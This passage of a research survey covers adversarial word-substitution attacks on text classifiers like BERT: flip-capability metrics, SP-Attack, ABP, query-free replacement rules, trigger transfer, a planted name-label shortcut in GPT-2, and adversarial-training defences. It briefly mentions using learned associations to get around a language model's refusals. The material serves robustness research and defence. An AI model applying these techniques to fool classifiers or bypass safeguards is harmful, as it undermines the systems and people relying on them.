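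κ(w) = (1/|D|) Σₓ A(x, w)

The robustness of the classifier is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position changes the label:

ρ = (1/(|D| · |V|)) Σₓ Σ_w (1 − A(x, w))

The two are closely related. The sum of the ones in the formula for ρ is |D| · |V|, so

ρ = 1 − (1/(|D| · |V|)) Σ_w Σₓ A(x, w)

For each word, the inner sum divided by |D| is κ(w). Therefore

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ_w κ(w)

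In other words, robustness is one minus the average flip capability.

Suppose a classifier gets five news items right and its vocabulary has four words. A 1 in the table means that the word can change the label of that item:

| | linux | online | market | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
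| κ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

There are 4 flips in 20 pairs, so ρ = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The four κ values average 0.2, which gives the same answer.

Most texts can be vulnerable even when ρ is high. In this example, an attacker who can choose the word succeeds on three of the five texts, or 60%. If all four flips were in one text, ρ would still be 0.8, but the attacker would succeed on only 20%. With one flip in each of four texts, the attacker would succeed on 80%. The attack success rate is the share of texts with at least one flip, while ρ also depends on how many words can flip each text.

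### Estimating κ without testing every swap

Computing κ exactly means trying every word at every position. Xu and colleagues leave out punctuation and word pieces, which reduces BERT's vocabulary to about 20,000 words. A 43-word news item therefore requires about 860,000 classifier runs.

Their faster method uses gradients to decide which swaps to test first:

1. Hide each word of the text in turn behind BERT's mask token. For each position, compute the log-probability of the correct label and its gradient at the embedding of the mask.
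2. Estimate the log-probability after putting word w in that position by adding the first-order score of the swap from the mask to w.
3. Sort all swaps by this estimate, lowest first, and run the classifier on them in that order. Stop after m failures in a row.
4. Sort the words again, this time by how many other texts with the same label they have already flipped. Test each word at the position where its estimate is lowest, and again stop after m failures in a row.

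Step 4 allows the attack to try words whose first-order gradient scores understate their effect. If "Linux" has already changed the label of many sports reports, it is worth trying on the next one even if its score there is poor.

The method checks each flip by running the classifier before counting it, so every counted flip is real. But it treats every untested swap as a failure, although some would have worked. The estimate of κ can therefore be too low but never too high. Since ρ is one minus the average κ, the estimate of ρ is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness. A larger m makes the bound tighter and the calculation slower.

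Xu and colleagues usually set m to 512. With that setting, the method needed 12,242 runs of the classifier per film review. By their count, these reviews average 32 words, so testing every swap would take about 640,000 runs.

The method also found more flips in the same time when it started from the mask than when it computed the gradient on the original text. It did worse when it tested each word only at its most promising position in the first round.

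### The exact measurement on BERT

Xu and colleagues also measured κ exactly for two BERT classifiers, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR. The exact values of ρ were 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR. Their later estimates for BERT on the same datasets, 91.5% and 86.4%, are slightly higher, as expected of upper bounds. If both sets of figures are for the same texts and classifiers, the fast method found about 93% of the flips on AG News and 84% on MR.

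Most words in the vocabulary could change some labels. On AG News, 95% of words could flip the labels of at least 6.5% of texts, and on MR, 95% could flip at least 12.4%. The top 0.1% of words, about 20, could flip 38.7% of AG News texts and 49.4% of MR texts. The last two figures appear to be minimums for each word on its own, since "Linux" alone had a κ of 49% on AG News.

With a ρ of 90.9%, there are about 1,800 words that would each change the label of an average news item if substituted in the right position. For an average film review, the number is about 3,200.

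The words with the highest κ depend on the task. On AG News, seven of the top ten relate to technology, and 899 of the top 1,000 are nouns. On MR, the top ten are mostly negative words such as "never", and the top 1,000 include 330 verbs.

The exact measurement used texts from the training set, but an attacker usually faces texts that the classifier has not seen. The fast method gives these estimates for both kinds:

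| Dataset | Accuracy | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| MR | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| SST-2 | 80.6% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% | 72.6% | 71.4% |

On new film reviews, the average word could change at least 22.8% of the correct labels. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, since the hate-speech classifier was slightly more accurate than the news classifier but roughly three times as many swaps changed its answer. The SST-2 result may not be typical, since BERT usually scores above 90% on that dataset.

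### From flips to adversarial examples

κ ignores meaning and grammar. If "never" replaces "highly" in "I highly recommend it", the review becomes negative and the classifier is right to change its answer, yet κ counts a flip. The figures above therefore measure how easily one word changes the classifier's output, and they overstate how often one word produces an adversarial example.

To find out how many flips are usable, Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries them at all positions in a text until it has found 50 versions that change the label or has run out of combinations. From these it selects the version with the highest value of

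3 · cos(x′, x) − 20 · PPL(x′)/PPL(x)

Here cos is the Universal Sentence Encoder similarity and PPL is the perplexity computed with BERT. The formula weights fluency far more than similarity. Raising the similarity from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.6 to the score, while a 10% rise in perplexity subtracts 2.

These are the success rates against BERT. An attack counted as successful only if the similarity exceeded 0.8. The one-word columns include only successes in which the attack changed a single word.

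| Dataset | SP-Attack | TextFooler | TextFooler, one word | CLARE | CLARE, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 65.2% | 11.1% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| MR | 93.5% | 72.4% | 35.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 63.6% | 28.8% | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 57.2% | 33.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% |

SP-Attack beat TextFooler on all four datasets and CLARE on two, with one changed word per text. It can succeed on far more texts than any single word could, because different words change the classifier's answer on different texts.

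The similarity requirement is weak, however. Chiang and Lee found that replacing a word with a random common one usually leaves sentence similarity above about 0.80, so a single bad swap would often pass. The human ratings are better evidence. For each of two datasets, Xu and colleagues took 100 texts on which all three attacks had succeeded and asked two crowdworkers to rate the similarity and fluency of each altered version from 1 to 5.

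| Dataset | Attack | Similarity | Fluency | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG News | CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| MR | TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| MR | CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

If these ratings hold for all successful attacks, SP-Attack produced a proper adversarial example for about 72% of the news items and 87% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. These rates are high for a one-word change and suggest that the weakness κ measures is largely real.

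These results warrant caution because the workers saw a label and said whether they agreed with it, which may have encouraged them to say yes, and because the study has no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who asked people to choose between positive and negative, found the opposite order, with TextFooler preserving the label far more often than CLARE.

SP-Attack needed 470 queries per film review, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, but its figure excludes the runs needed to estimate κ. If the estimate covers 1,000 reviews at 12,242 runs each, it takes about 12 million runs, and the attack saves runs overall only after about 12,000 reviews. It also requires gradients. The attack makes most sense for the insider Xu and colleagues describe, who needs to estimate κ only once. A defender can also estimate κ and use the flips as training examples.

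### Adversarial Boosting Preference

κ scores the incoming word without regard to the word it replaces, so it cannot favour synonyms. Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, score pairs of words instead. They run an ordinary attack, PWWS, on about 10,000 training texts and record which synonyms it uses. The possible synonyms of a word are its 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space.

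The score of a swap from w to w′, its Adversarial Boosting Preference (ABP), is the product of two numbers:

A(w, w′) = P(w, w′) × I(w, w′)

P is the number of times the attack replaced w with w′, divided by the number of times w occurred. I is the average fall in the classifier's output for the correct label after those replacements. If "good" occurs 1,000 times, and the attack changes it to "decent" 200 times with an average fall of 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If it changes "good" to "sweet" 50 times with an average fall of 0.6, the score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

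The number of replacements cancels out in the product, so A is the total fall that the swap caused divided by the number of occurrences of w. This is the average fall per occurrence, counting zero wherever the attack chose something else. A damaging swap therefore scores zero if PWWS never used it. Yu and colleagues compute the scores separately for each label, because replacing "good" helps an attacker mostly in positive reviews.

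They use the scores in two attacks. The first still queries the victim model:

1. Give each word in the text the score of its best swap, and make these swaps in descending order of score. Query the classifier after each one and stop when the label changes.
2. If it never changes, try further swaps at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher scores.
3. Once the text misleads the classifier, restore original words at random and keep each change that leaves the label wrong.

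The ranking therefore costs no queries. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 100.0% | 2.6% | 4,681 |
| IMDB | Particle swarm | 98.6% | 2.6% | 10,120 |
| IMDB | ABP with queries | 99.9% | 3.0% | 28 |
| MR | PWWS | 88.9% | 10.7% | 398 |
| MR | Particle swarm | 99.4% | 9.7% | 1,726 |
| MR | ABP with queries | 89.3% | 11.9% | 25 |

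ABP matched PWWS with far fewer queries. The first step alone succeeded on 85.2% of MR reviews with an average of three queries. ABP used half of the other 22 queries to try further swaps and half to undo unnecessary changes. When Yu and colleagues allowed only four queries per review, ABP still succeeded 71.6% of the time. PWWS never succeeded under that limit because it needs many more queries before its first change.

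As with κ, the preparation itself takes work. Running PWWS on 9,662 film reviews at about 398 queries each takes 3.8 million queries. An attacker who has to send them to the victim model would save queries overall only after attacking about 10,000 reviews, and a service might notice the preparation. An attacker who can prepare the scores on their own model avoids sending these queries to the victim. The method also needs many suitable texts, since success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number used in preparation.

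### Attacking without any queries

The second attack by Yu and colleagues replaces the 25% of words with the highest scores, without first querying the victim model, and then submits the result. Yu and colleagues compared this attack with NUTS and with the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. Ten volunteers judged whether altered versions of 50 film reviews from the MR dataset looked natural.

| Attack on BERT | IMDB | SST | MR | Judged natural (MR) |
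|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | 39.1% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 15.2% |
| NUTS | 3.9% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 38.1% |
| ABP without queries | 98.7% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 70.8% |

Volunteers judged 86.5% of the unaltered reviews natural, so ABP came much closer to normal text than either kind of trigger. It was less successful than ordinary triggers on short texts but far more successful on long ones, partly because it changes more words. A quarter of an average IMDB review is about 63 words, while a trigger adds only a few. Changing a quarter of the words is a lot compared with attacks that use queries.

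Yu and colleagues did not ask the volunteers whether the substitutions changed a text's meaning or label, which can happen even when the text reads naturally. In one published example, "seems to pursue" becomes "ostensibly to pursue", which leaves the sentence without a verb. The attack's success rates therefore show that the prepared scores carry over to new texts, but not how many of the resulting texts are valid.

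### A ranking taken from a network's filters

Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, rank the words that an attacker should damage, where κ ranks the words an attacker should put in. They train a small convolutional network on part of a dataset and read the ranking directly from its weights. Such a network has many filters, each a table of weights that slides along the text a few words at a time. If wᵢ is entry i of a word's embedding and F(f, s, i) is the weight of filter f for that entry at position s in its window, the importance of the word is

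Σ_f Σ_s Σᵢ |wᵢ · F(f, s, i)|

Because of the absolute values, this equals Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|, where cᵢ is the sum of the absolute weights for entry i over all filters and positions. The score therefore measures how large a word's embedding is in the entries that the filters weight most heavily. It does not depend on the label or the context, and two words with exactly opposite embeddings get the same score.

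The attack takes the 10, 20 or 40 highest-ranked words in each text and swaps two neighbouring letters in each word, so that "boring" becomes "broing". The victim models have no entry for such a misspelling, so they treat it as an unknown word. This is cruder than word substitution, but a substitution attack could also use the ranking to choose which words to replace first.

Marzban and colleagues compared the global ranking with that of DeepWordBug, which scores the words of each text separately. On IMDB, DeepWordBug lowered accuracy more, but the difference averaged less than one point. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, which have 20 possible labels, the global ranking lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more. It was also 39 times as fast, taking 164 seconds for 40,000 texts, while DeepWordBug took 6,323.

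A word ranking that ignores the individual text can do about as well as one made for that text, at least when the attacker damages many words. When the attacker targets 10 to 40 words in a text of about 200, the exact order matters less than it would for a single swap.

A more recent attack, from *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), uses a global ranking to choose words to insert. It targets models that match images to captions. The attack masks each word of every training caption, measures how far the caption's representation moves, and totals these shifts for each word across the dataset. The words with the highest totals then replace a word in new captions.

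Such rankings depend on the data used to build them. When Marzban and colleagues used the ranking from film reviews to attack the Stack Overflow questions, the attack did worse than choosing words at random.

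## Why the same words work on different texts and models

A word such as "Linux" can mislead a classifier on many news items, and a phrase that misleads one classifier often misleads others. The two main explanations are that classifiers trained on the same data learn the same accidental links between words and labels, and that classifiers built from the same parts, such as pretrained embeddings, share the weaknesses of those parts. Experiments support both explanations, but neither covers every case.

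### "Definitely" and "certainly"

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, illustrate the first explanation with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each word. The weight of word l for label y is

w_ly = log(D_ly / D_y)

Here D_ly is the number of times the word occurs in training texts with that label, and D_y is the total number of words in those texts. With two labels, 0 and 1, each occurrence of the word moves the score towards label 1 by

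δ_l = w_l1 − w_l0

In their example, "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews, while its synonym "certainly" does not. Suppose the positive and negative reviews contain a million words each, with these counts:

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| definitely | 60 | 40 | 0.405 |

Neither "certainly" nor "definitely" is praise, but the classifier treats every "definitely" as evidence that a review is positive. Suppose a review contains "certainly" twice and the classifier assigns it a 67% probability of being negative. The log-odds of "positive" are then −0.7. Replacing both words with "definitely" adds 0.81, which raises the log-odds to 0.11 and the probability of "positive" to 53%. The classifier now labels the review positive, although the review's meaning has not changed.

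### How often chance produces such a word

If a word has no real connection with the label, its δ differs from zero only by chance. Kuleshov and colleagues show that δ then approximately follows a normal distribution around zero, with variance

σ² = (1/D₀ + 1/D₁)(1/p − 1)

where p is the word's true share of the text. Among V such words, the expected number with a δ above some threshold γ is

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

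where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For a word that makes up 50 of every million words, σ is 0.2 in this example, so "definitely" lies about two standard deviations from zero. Out of 10,000 words this common, about 210 would lean at least as far towards "positive" by chance, and just as many towards "negative".

An attacker can also choose among synonyms. A single synonym has a 2% chance of leaning that far in the useful direction, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 35%.

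More data makes such accidents rarer. With ten times as much text, σ falls to 0.063, and almost no word of this frequency would lean as far as "definitely" does. But for rare words, expected to occur only five times with each label, σ is 0.63, and about a quarter of them would pass the threshold.

Kuleshov and colleagues also mention causes that more data would not remove. A word can have several uses, as in "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad", or a topic may really be more common with one label. For example, spam might mention dogs more often than cats.

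### Tests on reviews, spam and genes

Kuleshov and colleagues attacked several classifiers by replacing about 10% of the words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding space. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 44.5% for Naive Bayes and from 94.7% to 33.2% for a recurrent network. On spam, the accuracy of Naive Bayes fell from 97.1% to 15.1%. Random changes moved accuracy by less than two points on both datasets, so the choice of words matters. People correctly labelled 93% of the original Yelp reviews and 87% of the altered ones, although some swaps were poor, such as "largest" for "worst".

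The best evidence for the role of word counts comes from testing the altered reviews on other classifiers. Naive Bayes uses only word counts, yet reviews altered to mislead it also lowered the recurrent network's accuracy to 80.8% and a convolutional network's from 94.2% to 79.9%. Reviews altered to mislead any of the other neural networks lowered the accuracy of these two by less. Even so, most of the altered reviews did not mislead the other classifiers.

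Chance cannot explain all of their results. They also attacked classifiers that distinguish mouse genes from scrambled copies, by changing the DNA in ways that leave the resulting protein the same. The accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 88.5% to 8.7%. This classifier counts only 256 four-letter strings across 100,000 training sequences, so each string occurs many thousands of times and accidental imbalances between the two classes should be tiny. The attack probably exploited real differences between genes and scrambled copies.

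### Planting a link between a name and a label

An uneven word count across classes changes a Naive Bayes score by definition, and Kuleshov and colleagues assume in their theory that it also changes a neural network's score. To test this assumption, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

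When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, adding the "negative" actor's name to positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%, and adding the "positive" actor's name to negative reviews cut it from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the share was 1%, the model misclassified every review with the misleading name.

Even an imperfect link lowered accuracy by four points when a name appeared in 0.1% of reviews, or about 25, and had its usual label in 80% of them. Chance alone can produce an imbalance like this, since about one in 500 words that occur in 25 reviews would appear in at least 20 positive ones.

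Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these heads focused on the name and pushed the output towards a label. The researchers then took the activity that the "negative" name caused along this route and copied it into runs with a neutral name. This reproduced more than half of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

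### Shared embeddings

Li, Liu and colleagues tested the second explanation in their 2021 paper *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. They trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained embeddings from GloVe, the similar tool FastText, or BERT. They then searched for three-word triggers against a recurrent network and tried them on other networks.

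The table shows how well these triggers worked on a convolutional network. Each number is a trigger's success rate divided by the success rate of a trigger made for that network, so 1 means the two worked equally well.

| Dataset | Embeddings of the attacked network | Tested with FastText | Tested with GloVe | Tested with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | FastText | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | GloVe | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
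| Yelp | BERT | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | FastText | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | GloVe | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

On Yelp, triggers found on one network worked best on another when both used the same embeddings. Word counts can't explain this, because all the networks learned from the same reviews. It is probably because a network reacts similarly to words with similar embeddings. If GloVe places a neutral word close to negative ones, every network that keeps GloVe's vectors fixed starts with the same error.

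On SST-2, triggers transferred readily between FastText and GloVe, but not between either of them and BERT, so triggers can transfer without identical embeddings. In *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), the trigger "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" also cut accuracy on negative film reviews from 80.3% to 8.1% for a network with one kind of embedding, and from 86.9% to 35% for a network with another.

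They found this trigger without any training data. They searched for lists of words that the network labeled with high confidence, then used these lists in place of real reviews. Words in these lists tended to have occurred unusually often with that label in the training data. Their average rank on this measure ranged from the 68th to the 82nd percentile across three datasets, while randomly chosen words would average near the 50th. The network's weights thus preserve some imbalances in its training data, which an attacker can recover from the model alone.

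### Transfer among 63 classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) carried out the most detailed study of transfer, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 classifiers, from one-layer recurrent networks to BERT, on AG News and on the short film reviews in MR. They attacked each classifier with PWWS and a genetic algorithm, using WordNet synonyms, and tested 500 successful adversarial examples on the other classifiers.

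Some classifiers are easier to mislead than others, so Yuan and colleagues first measured a base rate for each. They trained two copies from different random starting weights, attacked one and tested the examples on the other. The table shows how many percentage points lower the transfer rate was when the attacked classifier differed from the tested one in a single respect:

| Difference | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
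|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding type | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in all four tests, although the differences were small for the genetic attack. This fits the count-based explanation, because tokenisation determines which units a model can link to a label. A word-level network has a separate embedding for "definitely", while a character-level network has to recognise the word from letters that also appear in thousands of other words.

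Transfer was also asymmetric. With PWWS on AG News, examples made to fool recurrent networks misled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while examples made to fool BERT-family models misled recurrent networks 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models rely on more of the words in a text, so changing a few has less effect.

Only 44.8% of the examples transferred even between two recurrent networks. All of these networks had learned from the same texts, so models trained on the same word counts can still make different mistakes. The attack may be partly responsible for the low rate, because PWWS stops as soon as the label changes. Many of its examples therefore barely mislead the classifier under attack, and a slightly different classifier may still get them right.

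Li and colleagues note that, contrary to Yuan and colleagues, they found embeddings more important than architecture. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because Li and colleagues count BERT as a type of embedding, although it also has its own architecture and splits words into pieces, which Yuan and colleagues treat as separate factors. The other two types, GloVe and FastText, were nearly interchangeable on SST-2. They were not on Yelp, perhaps because Li and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed, while Yuan and colleagues used them as starting values that training could apparently change.

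### Replacement rules from an ensemble

If many classifiers make the same mistakes, an attacker should be able to write down swaps that work on most of them. Yuan and colleagues did this by attacking an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose raw scores they averaged. To choose the group, they gave each possible set S the score

f(S) = (1/|T|) Σ_t max_s min_a r(s, t, a)

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of examples made for classifier s with attack a that also mislead classifier t, and T is the set of all classifiers. For each target, the formula takes the best result among the members of S but the worse of the two attacks, so a set scores well only if it covers many kinds of classifier. A genetic algorithm searched for the best sets. Adding classifiers beyond six helped little.

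They then turned the ensemble's behaviour into rules:

1. Take a training text x with label y, and replace one word w with a synonym w′ to get x′.
2. Add up how far the ensemble's score for y falls and how far its scores for all other labels rise.
3. Average this sum over every place in the training data where the swap is possible with label y. The result is the strength of the rule "replace w with w′ in texts labelled y".
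4. To attack a new text, apply the strongest rules first, until 30% of the words have changed.

The attack needs no queries. It resembles the ABP scores of Yu and colleagues, but those count only the swaps that an earlier attack used.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules from word counts alone. These use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would if the two were unrelated. A swap is strong if the old word goes with the correct label and the new word goes with another. These are the success rates:

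| Dataset | Classifiers | Rules from ensemble | Rules from counts | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | All 63 | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| AG News | BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| MR | All 63 | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| MR | BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

The ensemble's rules succeeded nearly as often as PWWS, which needed roughly 100 to 180 queries per text, except against BERT on MR. The rules built from word counts use no classifier, yet they achieved 90% of the success of the ensemble's rules on MR and 57% on AG News. Word counts therefore seem to explain most of the shared mistakes on film reviews and over half on news. However, changing 30% of the words is a lot, and Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with random synonyms, which would also succeed on some texts.

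The rules reflect both accidental and real imbalances. One replaces "web" with "network" in positive film reviews, and another replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" in negative ones. Judging by their PMI scores, "web" occurred only in positive training reviews and "network" only in negative ones, almost certainly by chance. A third rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews. "Mediocre" really is more negative, so a classifier that reacts to this swap isn't simply making a mistake.

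### Links that a model ignores

A word can be linked to a label in the data without affecting the model. Li and colleagues took the five words with the highest PMI in SST-2 and used each as a trigger. Each misled a recurrent network on 10% to 20% of texts and a convolutional network on 10% to 50%, but none misled a network with a single self-attention layer. They suggest that self-attention, which gives each word a representation that depends on the other words, makes a network less likely to rely on single words.

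BERT also consists of self-attention layers, but it isn't immune. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface features associated with particular labels in MNLI, such as a negation in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions. They had a language model remove each feature without changing the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT relied on nine of ten such features and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on the same data. Neither relied on the feature with an odds ratio of 10, which indicates a very strong association with the label.

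In the same test on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 features based on sentiment words, and removing them moved BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. BERT can be stable under typical rewording and still fail on the worst available swap, so this result is compatible with the high flip capability (κ) of many words. The test measured the average effect of an edit meant to preserve the label, while κ counts a word as successful if it works at any one position, regardless of meaning.

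### Predictions for a new classifier

If word counts are the cause, a new classifier trained on the same texts should make many of the same mistakes, even with a different architecture. Yuan and colleagues tested this on SNLI with three models that weren't used to make the rules. The rules succeeded on 68% to 74% of texts, about the same as TextFooler, which used about 24 queries per text.

If shared parts are the cause, mistakes should also carry over to a classifier trained on different texts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* tests this. Triggers found on a recurrent network trained on short film reviews lowered the accuracy of a similar network trained on IMDB by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. In the opposite direction, the drops were 34 and 30 points. Chance is a poor explanation, because accidental imbalances in one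 collection should rarely recur in another. But real habits of film reviewers would appear in both collections, so they could also explain the result.

The two explanations also differ on what balancing the training data would achieve. If every word occurred equally often with each label, all the Naive Bayes weights would cancel out, but the classifier would be useless because it relies on words like "excellent" being more common in praise. A developer would have to balance only the words that shouldn't matter, such as "definitely" or an actor's name.

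Several kinds of words would remain influential. "Linux" is genuine evidence that a news item is about technology, and "mediocre" is criticism. A word like "awfully" can be balanced overall and still point to a label in certain phrases. If the second explanation is right, words with misleading pretrained embeddings would also keep some influence.

Experiments with partial balancing are consistent with this explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT on MNLI with a method that reduces the influence of the features they had found, partly by reweighting examples. Accuracy on HANS, a test where the words two sentences share are a poor guide to the answer, rose from 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 65.0%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data did not help, probably because the earlier layers still encoded the learned patterns.

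### Evidence from larger language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that larger models also learn accidental links, though most of those links are not to single words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that an attacker can use these associations to get around a model's refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because it is unknown whether these models trained on the dataset that contains the link.

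Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), raising spurious correlation in the training data from 10% to 90% lowered average accuracy on one instruction-following task from 40.1% to 37.1%. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 42.4% to 38.2%, a larger drop than in the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

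Developers train chatbots on data about which answers people prefer, and this data also contains such links. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a set of human preferences and found that, in one part of it, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties such as length and formatting, not particular words. They did not test whether any model had learned these features.

Text unrelated to a task can also steer a model across many inputs. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) showed this for models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using only the models' outputs to find the prompts. What causes this inside the models is still unknown. It is also unclear whether synonym rules like those of Yuan and colleagues would transfer between today's largest models, since these studies concern sentence structure, formatting and whole prompts rather than word swaps.

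## Whether training on embedding perturbations protects against word swaps

Training a classifier on embedding perturbations gives it some protection against word swaps, but published results disagree about how much. For BERT on film reviews, reported gains in accuracy under TextFooler range from about 2 to 46 percentage points. Differences in training explain part of this range, and differences in testing may explain some of the rest.

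### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text with the highest loss that any permitted change to the text can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(z), y) over all z in A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of permitted variants of the text x. Suppose one choice of weights gives a review a loss of 0.05, but a permitted change raises it to 2.0. Another choice gives the same review a loss of 0.10, and no permitted change raises it above 0.40. The first choice is better under the ordinary training objective, and the second is better under the adversarial one.

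In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of texts, it holds the weights fixed and searches A(x) for a damaging version of each one, then holds those versions fixed and adjusts the weights. The search seldom finds the true maximum, so a trained classifier can still fail on versions the search missed.

The methods differ mainly in their choice of A(x):

- **A ball around the embeddings.** A(x) contains every X + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, whether or not any words lie there.
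- **A region or step tied to synonyms.** The method uses embeddings, but a list of permitted words determines where it may go.
- **Actual texts.** A(x) contains only versions of the text with real words swapped in.

### FreeLB and Fast Adversarial Training

For each batch, FreeLB takes several gradient steps on the embedding perturbation δ, keeping it inside a ball. Each backward pass also produces gradients for the weights, which FreeLB averages over the steps and applies in a single update. Its main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. A later version, FreeLB++, uses a larger ball to make the classifier more robust.

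In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) also defend a model by training it on perturbations within the embedding ball. They argue that the training shouldn't depend on a synonym list, because a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will choose.

Their method, FAT, takes only one gradient step per text. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of their entries, so the extra steps seem to add little. Perturbations of the same text also changed little from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next, with 77% to 97% of the signs staying the same. FAT therefore starts each perturbation with a small random shift in the direction of the previous one:

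δ₀ = u ⊙ sign(δ′) / √(nd), δ = δ₀ + ε g/‖g‖

Here δ′ is the perturbation from the previous epoch, u is a table of random numbers between 0 and 0.05, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The text has n words, each represented by d numbers, g is the gradient at X + δ₀, and ε is 0.2.

FAT needs two backward passes per text, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, while a five-step method needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much compute as ten epochs of five-step training. The table shows BERT's accuracy under two attacks. QNLI is the task of judging whether a passage answers a question.

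| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | QNLI, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.3% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Five steps, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 28.1% |
| FAT with a random start | 67.3% | 49.8% | 60.8% | 48.6% | 44.8% |
| FAT | 70.8% | 55.1% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts did not fall. FAT also raised accuracy under GBDA, an attack that uses the classifier's own gradients, from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB and from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News.

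It is less clear why FAT works so well. One-step and five-step perturbations are nearly the same, so the number of steps can't by itself explain the difference between 67.3% and 26.3% on IMDB. Yang, Liu and He attribute much of it to the additional epochs, but they don't report results for a classifier trained for 30 epochs without perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from longer training alone. They also copied the first two rows from an earlier paper instead of running those methods themselves, so differences in setup may contribute to the gap.

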